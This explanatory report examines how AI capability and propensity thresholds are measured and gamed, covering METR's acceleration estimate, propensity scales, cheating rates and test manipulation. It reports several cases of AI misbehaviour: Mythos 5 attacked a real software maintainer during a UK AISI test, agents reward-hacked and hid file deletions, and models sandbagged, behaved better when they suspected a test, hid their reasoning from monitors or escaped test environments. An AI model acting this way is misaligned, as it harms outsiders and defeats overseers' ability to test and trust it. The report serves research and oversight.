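Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. The company is concerned that faster research could bring all the other dangerous abilities within a short time. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, it considers the threshold met if it finds either full substitution or dramatic acceleration.

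*Full substitution* means that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. Models would meet this definition if they could do all the work at four times the cost of the staff, but not if they needed people for a tenth of the work.

*Dramatic acceleration* concerns the pace of progress across models and has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the normal rate. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

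A footnote to the policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together, these changes have the same effect as a ninefold increase in compute. Two normal years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

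Doubling researchers' output would not be enough to reach this pace. If training compute still triples each year, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

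Researchers also need compute for experiments, so extra labour alone has diminishing effects. In Cotra's simple model, algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on experimental compute:

*rate of algorithmic progress = √labour × √experimental compute*

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. This assumes that labour and compute count equally. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, but self-reports are weak evidence. If Cotra's model is roughly right, a survey in which researchers said AI had doubled their productivity would be evidence against dramatic acceleration.

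### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside check of Anthropic's pace so far. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

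METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an internal index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analytical choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

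This sounds like Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate, but the two measures differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | AI capabilities as a whole | Performance on well-specified tasks |
| Baseline | The expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations, both without significant AI help | Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |
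| AI's share | Plausibly a substantial part of the doubling | Probably a majority of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent |
| Timing | Progress that Anthropic observes or expects | Mainly progress that had already happened |

A well-specified task has clear instructions and a checkable result. Much research is less well specified, because people must choose which questions to ask and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. If models improve more slowly at such work, METR's figure overstates their overall progress. METR is uncertain how well its benchmark results reflect wider real-world ability.

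The baselines could bias the estimated acceleration in either direction. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, so if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, using it as the baseline would make the acceleration look too large. But if AI was already helping researchers in 2025, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the true acceleration would be larger than estimated.

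Even if both measures were identical, the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because a value of 2 lies well inside METR's confidence interval. Anthropic's own estimates had been just as close to the threshold. Its public August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version described a true figure above two as plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

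Anthropic's conclusion then changed within days. In a technical report published on 9 November, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold but that this assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's research as a whole.

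Forecasts can give earlier warning of faster progress than benchmarks, which measure finished models and so show a speedup only after the research behind it has taken place. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

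Public models are a poor substitute for internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. A regulator enforcing a threshold like this one would therefore need a company's internal results, and would still have to decide what to do with an estimate of 1.9.

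### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Training compute avoids many of these problems, because a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, but run at 40 per cent of that speed, perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second in total. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. An inspector can check the figure against purchase records, electricity use and computer logs. The calculation doesn't require eliciting capabilities from the model, so the model cannot change the result by performing badly.

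Compute becomes a poorer guide to ability as training grows more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models dating from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, developers could match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The newer model would be just as capable but would fall below the EU threshold.

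Anthropic's recent progress is a more direct example. METR's main estimate is that the company's models began to improve about twice as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If that estimate is right, an official who watched only the models' training compute would have missed the change.

A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as better prompting, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Any further training a technique required typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the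 original training. By this measure, a single good technique could let a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP perform some tasks as well as one trained with more than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute figure also does not show what a model is good at. Two developers can use the same amount of compute, one for a model that analyzes virology papers and the other for a model that translates novels. An authority could lower a compute threshold every year to keep up with efficiency gains, but the threshold would then cover more models like the translator, and the authority would still have to test each one to find out which were dangerous.

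## How is propensity measured, and does it predict real behaviour?

Two models with similar skills can behave very differently. In simulated hacking challenges, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to uninvolved outsiders in 60 per cent of runs, while a later model, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent. These figures come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A rule based on hacking skill would probably restrict both in the same way.

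The best argument for restricting systems by propensity is that a rule that ignores conduct treats careful and reckless systems alike, which gives developers little reason to improve a model's behaviour. Under a propensity rule, a developer could earn lighter limits by training a model to respect its instructions, without making it any less skilled.

The argument works only if testers can measure how a model behaves before release and if the results predict how it behaves afterwards. UK AISI calls finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do.

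### A scale for propensity

Exam designers have a standard formula for capability:

*P = σ(a(θ − b))*

P is the chance that a system succeeds at a task. θ (theta) is the system's capability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. The positive number a sets how sharply P rises as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P is 0.5 when capability equals difficulty, and more capability always raises it.

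To model propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

*P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))*

Here θ is the system's position on a propensity scale, for example from reckless to cautious. The ideal band runs from b_l to b_u. The first curve falls towards zero when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The factor A scales P to equal 1 in the middle of the band. For narrow bands, the method also increases a, which keeps P close to 0.5 at the two limits.

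One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, the formula gives a system at −1 a 100 per cent chance of choosing correctly, compared with 54 per cent for a system at 1 and 4 per cent for one at 3, which almost always takes the safe $10.

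Some legal restrictions would need only one side of the band. A rule against attacking bystanders, for example, would need an upper limit on propensity but no lower limit. Without a lower limit, the first curve equals 1 everywhere, and P falls as the propensity rises.

The researchers tested the model on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would usually reflect a bias rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used a written scale to estimate the ideal band for each question. The researchers then calculated the value of θ that best fit each system's right and wrong answers. They studied twelve AI systems, from six families plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

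Without special instructions, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extreme risk-seeking, while a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10.

To see whether these scales helped to predict behaviour elsewhere, the researchers used 360 separate questions, half of which had no answer in the text provided. They trained a statistical predictor to predict whether a model would respond correctly. One version used only the capabilities each question required, and another also used the question's ideal band for ultracrepidarianism. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the extra information raised the average score by about 0.02, for example from 0.673 to 0.689 when the models had neutral instructions.

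On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities improved predictions by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark. When it had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. Propensity scores therefore add a little to predictions of exam answers. The researchers expect them to matter more for agents doing long tasks, but did not test this.

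### How often current models misbehave

Most safety tests of agents count how often a model misbehaves. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of *reward hacking*, where an agent satisfies the check on its work without doing the work properly. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

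Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. These rates differ so much that a modest measurement error would not change the overall pattern, but it could easily change the order of the models that cheated least. In a test of 500 independent runs, for example, 0.8 per cent would be four cheating runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2 per cent.

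An average also hides where the cheating occurs. A model that cheats in 4 per cent of runs could do so occasionally in every scenario, or every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. In the second case, a developer could address the problem by keeping the model away from that kind of task.

It is less clear whether petty cheating predicts serious harm. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it does. Anthropic research in August 2026 gives this view some experimental support, finding that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour (summarised in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). But this finding concerns what training does to a model, and it doesn't establish that a model with twice the cheating rate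 is twice as dangerous.

Measured cheating rates also depend on testers noticing the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models UK AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its cheating figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

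Testers can reduce the problem by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes programming tasks with built-in cheats that software can detect automatically. The method reliably detects the planted cheats, but a model may still find one that nobody planted.

### The UK AISI incident and its replays

In July 2026, AI agents showed a propensity for unauthorised action on the real internet during a UK AISI test of models' hacking skills. The test was a *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned some safety filters off. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations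 in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, an attack on a target through software it might use. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted text intended to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

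Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. If it had merely misunderstood its situation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the internet.

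The clarifications made no difference to the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 in place. Adding an explicit prohibition to the clarifications, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The replays also began when the attack was already under way, so they measure how readily the model stops an attack rather than how often it starts one.

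The researchers separately asked Mythos 5 about the same situation. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the other six models, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question's wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

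A regulator therefore cannot establish a model's propensity by interviewing it. Its written reasoning is better evidence, though still incomplete. Across models, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid reason the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it biased the model's reasoning, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

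To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. Every challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
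| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom may have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be too difficult, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might attack. A low rate of misconduct can reflect a lack of ability as well as restraint, and a propensity rule based only on the rate would reward both.

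The results agree with the real incident in one respect, because Mythos 5 behaved worst in both. But the researchers designed the simulations after the incident and modelled them on it, so the results did not predict it. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might act differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers could not confidently attribute their lower rates to better behaviour.

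### The statistics of rare behaviour

A propensity is how often a system behaves in a certain way, so showing that a behaviour is very rare takes many tests, whereas one success can prove a capability.

Suppose a model misbehaves at an unknown rate p. The chance that it behaves well in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, a tester can set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

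*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If a tester sees no instance of a behaviour in n runs, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which shows only that its attack rate in such challenges is probably below 1 per cent. That result is consistent with up to 10,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. The 1 per cent bound also assumes that the runs were independent, but they may not have been, because they consisted of three attempts at each of 100 scenarios. If all three attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 100 independent results and the upper bound would be 3 per cent.

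In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants on AI safety research. They found no confirmed cases, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with the work. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so a refusal should not count as evidence that the model would not have done so.

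To show that a model's rate of misconduct is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 runs without misconduct. If one run fails, the developer needs about 474,000 runs. If each run took an hour, a thousand computers could finish 300,000 in less than two weeks. Inventing enough realistic, distinct situations would be harder, and a person or an automated system would have to check every record for misconduct. Testing against limits on common behaviour, such as xAI's dishonesty threshold for its models, takes far fewer runs.

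If a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of independent runs, it will cheat in an average of eight runs out of 1,000, and the chance that it cheats in at least one of them is 1 − 0.992^1,000, or 99.97 per cent.

Testers can make failures easier to find by choosing situations that provoke them, as UK AISI did when it gave agents a challenge they had already failed. To predict behaviour in real use, testers must also know how often such situations arise there. If a model attacks in 60 per cent of these situations, it will attack in 6 of every 100,000 jobs when they make up one in 10,000 of its jobs, and in 600 of every 100,000 when they make up one in 100.

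Records of real use could supply the missing figure, but it depends heavily on which records are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model probably had no opportunity for such an attack. Three of the four incidents occurred in a set of roughly 141,000 hacking-test transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. In the UK AISI challenge, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in about one run in five.

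The figures do not contradict one another, because they come from different models and tasks. But they show that a developer could make almost any model look safe by including enough transcripts of harmless work, so a propensity rule would have to define what counts as an opportunity to cause harm.

Reports from users are even harder to turn into rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the same agents completed without incident. The collection can help testers decide which behaviours to look for, but a regulator could not use it to compare two models.

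### How stable a propensity is

A developer who measures a model's propensity usually does so with particular instructions, tools and surroundings. Changing any of these can change the result.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to shift their models' propensities with seven sets of instructions, ranging from strongly biased in one direction to strongly biased in the other. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the bias in the instructions and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. One exception was an Nvidia model that hardly responded to instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12. Even the phrasing of a user's message affects how much a model flatters or agrees with the user, according to research summarised in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

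This makes instructions useful as a safeguard, but a customer who can write instructions can also override the behaviour the developer measured. Tools have a similar effect. In one simulated challenge, Mythos 5 abandoned an attack after it could not get a working email account or pass the test that the code-sharing site GitHub uses to block automated sign-ups. A customer who connected the model to a mailbox would remove the first obstacle.

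Other agents can change a model's behaviour even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated.

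The effect also carried over to a different problem with no teammates' submissions to look at. The share of agents that cheated again was 70 per cent among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Testing these agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often they would cheat as a team.

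Propensity can also change from one model version to the next, sometimes for the worse. In UK AISI's simulations, Anthropic's later models attacked less than its earlier ones, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. One model's good record is therefore weak evidence of how the same company's next model will behave.

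Further training can change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it. Companies often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it a little more on examples from their own work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found that models could become dishonest across different subjects when flawed examples made up only 1 to 5 per cent of the data. In a set of 10,000 examples, that is 100 to 500, few enough for a company to overlook. Reducing the share of flawed examples improved honesty only slightly.

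Liu and colleagues also studied agents that change as they work, by storing memories and building new tools. These agents can pick up unsafe shortcuts after release even if nobody retrains the model. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.

A propensity test therefore covers one version of a system in one setting, and a developer would have to repeat it after any substantial change. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, each repeat could require another 300,000 clean runs. When a model's weights are open, anyone can fine-tune it, and an authority may never learn that there is a new version to test.

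## How can developers and models manipulate each test?

Developers have a reason to distort the findings that a restriction depends on, because they may lose a lot of money if they cannot sell their newest model. A model can also distort its own test results, possibly without the developer knowing.

| Manipulation | Who does it | Cost | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling a product | Developer | Almost nothing | Often, from design records and customers |
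| Testing weakly or reporting selectively | Developer | Almost nothing | Only by repeating the tests or seeing every result |
| Staying just under a numerical limit | Developer | A little lost performance | The number is visible, but the motive rarely is |
| Sandbagging | Model, or a developer who trains it to | Nothing for the model, some training for the developer | Rarely from scores alone |
| Training to the test | Developer | Some extra training | Yes, with tests the developer has not seen |
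| Behaving better when a test seems likely | Model | Nothing | Only by studying real use or the model's internals |

### Relabelling a product

Sellers of synthetic stimulants once labelled them "bath salts" and "not for human consumption" to avoid drug laws. The maker of a nudification app could similarly call it a virtual fitting room without changing its code. But customers still have to find the product, so a seller who hides its purpose from the authorities also hides it from many buyers. Losing those buyers matters less to a developer with a few private customers, such as a firm that builds attack software for one government.

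An investigator who distrusts the label can check records from the time of design. Engineers rely on these records, so a false specification would mislead the company's own team. The people who wrote them usually did not know what an investigator would ask years later. To invent a new purpose afterwards, a company would have to alter its emails, code history, training data and invoices consistently, including copies held by suppliers and former staff, which would take far more work than writing a misleading press release.

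American courts draw a similar distinction. They generally accept records that a business makes at the time of an event as part of its regular activity. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement after a fatal crash as such a record, because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation.

Design records become less reliable once developers know that a law depends on them. In *United States v. Google* (2024), an antitrust case, the judge found that Google had trained its employees to avoid incriminating words in writing. Under a law against AI systems "intended to replace human researchers", developers would probably avoid that phrase from their first meeting. Training data and reward functions would remain better evidence of intent.

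### Lowering a capability score

A developer can lower a capability score without changing the model, by giving testers little time or choosing tests that barely involve the dangerous ability. Honest testers also fail to draw out a model's full ability, so readers cannot tell from a low score whether the developer intended it.

Selective reporting is even harder to detect, because the reported score is genuine. Suppose a law restricts models that can exploit at least half of a large set of known flaws, and a model can exploit 52 per cent of them. In a test of 100 randomly chosen flaws, it has about a 31 per cent chance of scoring below 50. If the developer runs five such tests and reports only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below the limit is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84 per cent. A regulator could prevent this by making developers register every test in advance and disclose all the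 results.

Developers can also aim just below a numerical limit. Some French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) showed that unusually many firms stay just below that size. An AI developer could likewise plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 1 per cent below the EU's threshold, much as chip makers have redesigned chips to fit export limits. Economists could see the pattern in France because they had data on thousands of firms. Only a handful of developers train the largest models, so an outsider could not easily tell a deliberate choice from a coincidence.

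Expert judgement removes the numerical target but gives the developer more freedom to interpret the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. He asks what biological test result would have triggered the next threshold. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a decision is sound or just convenient unless the company answers such questions in advance.

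### Sandbagging by models

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that language models could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on general tests. Later that year, Apollo Research found that some leading models deliberately underperformed when they learned that a high score would lead developers to remove an ability. The researchers had not asked them to underperform, but had designed the situation to give them a reason to.

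UK AISI reviewed the evidence in December 2025. It found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

The same month, UK AISI published the results of testing ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The investigators could not reliably distinguish models that researchers had altered to underperform from ordinary ones. Further training on correct answers often brought out the hidden ability, but it could also improve an ordinary model. A regulator applying a capability rule can accept that ambiguity, because the regulator wants to know the most a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

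Newer research examines how well models can conceal what they are doing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The report adds that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

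Investigators who look for sandbagging in a model's written reasoning may therefore find less of it. But the researchers had instructed the models to leave things out, and they gave no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use. Developers have started to report on the problem. For example, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

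Models can also raise their scores by cheating. Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test environment and looked up the answers online. Another model, given a hacking test that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Cheating inflates the score for the ability being tested, but a successful escape is evidence of a different dangerous ability.

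### Better behaviour during tests

A developer can train a model on scenarios like those in a propensity test. The model may learn to behave well in general, which is what the rule was meant to encourage, or it may learn only to handle those scenarios, which improves the score but leaves the danger in place. An authority can tell which has happened by keeping some tests secret and comparing the model's results on them with its results on the public ones.

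A model that recognises tests can produce a similar gap without any such training. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

In 96 per cent of cases in UK AISI's research from December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so testers could rarely assume that it had taken their scenario for ordinary work. The figure does not show whether the model was convinced it was in a test, whether the suspicion changed its behaviour, or how often it has the same suspicion in real use. If it also suspected a test in 90 per cent of real jobs, the two settings would look much alike to it, and test results might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

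How much a good test record shows depends on whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Suppose such a model behaves well in all of 300 independent test runs. If suspicion makes no difference, all 300 runs count, and the model's rate of misconduct is probably below 1 per cent. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 4 per cent of runs without suspicion are informative. Those 12 runs show only that the rate is probably below about 22 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the model writes down every suspicion, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always do so.

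Researchers can check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test but doesn't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an Anthropic audit that did this. In 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, an AI judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

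Experiments that estimate how evaluation awareness affects models' behavior disagree. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true aim changed its performance substantially, and telling it a false aim changed it substantially in the opposite direction. The models that most often stated a wrong aim had the largest gaps between tests and real work. A propensity rule based on these tests could restrict a model that behaves acceptably in use.

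Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, showed the more worrying pattern of cheating much less when told it was being tested. In a small experiment, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) added a line to a programming task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it rests on a single line of text and a couple of days' work, but it suggests that the effect of test awareness can change from one version of a model to the next.

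Bad behaviour is informative even when a model suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 had no valid reason to think its targets were simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

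### Kimi K3.1 Pro and genuine reductions

A developer can also lower a test score by making the model less dangerous. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. In Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 per cent, and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

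This looks like compliance rather than manipulation, because Moonshot appears to have reduced the model's ability and not just its score. The model's failure rate on the tasks doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the reduction removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over its predecessor, K3, so the released model is still much better at hacking.

The reduction may not last, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on the missing material. K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. An evaluator could measure how much training it takes to get from 81 per cent back to 90.5. If a day on one chip is enough, the cuts provide little protection.

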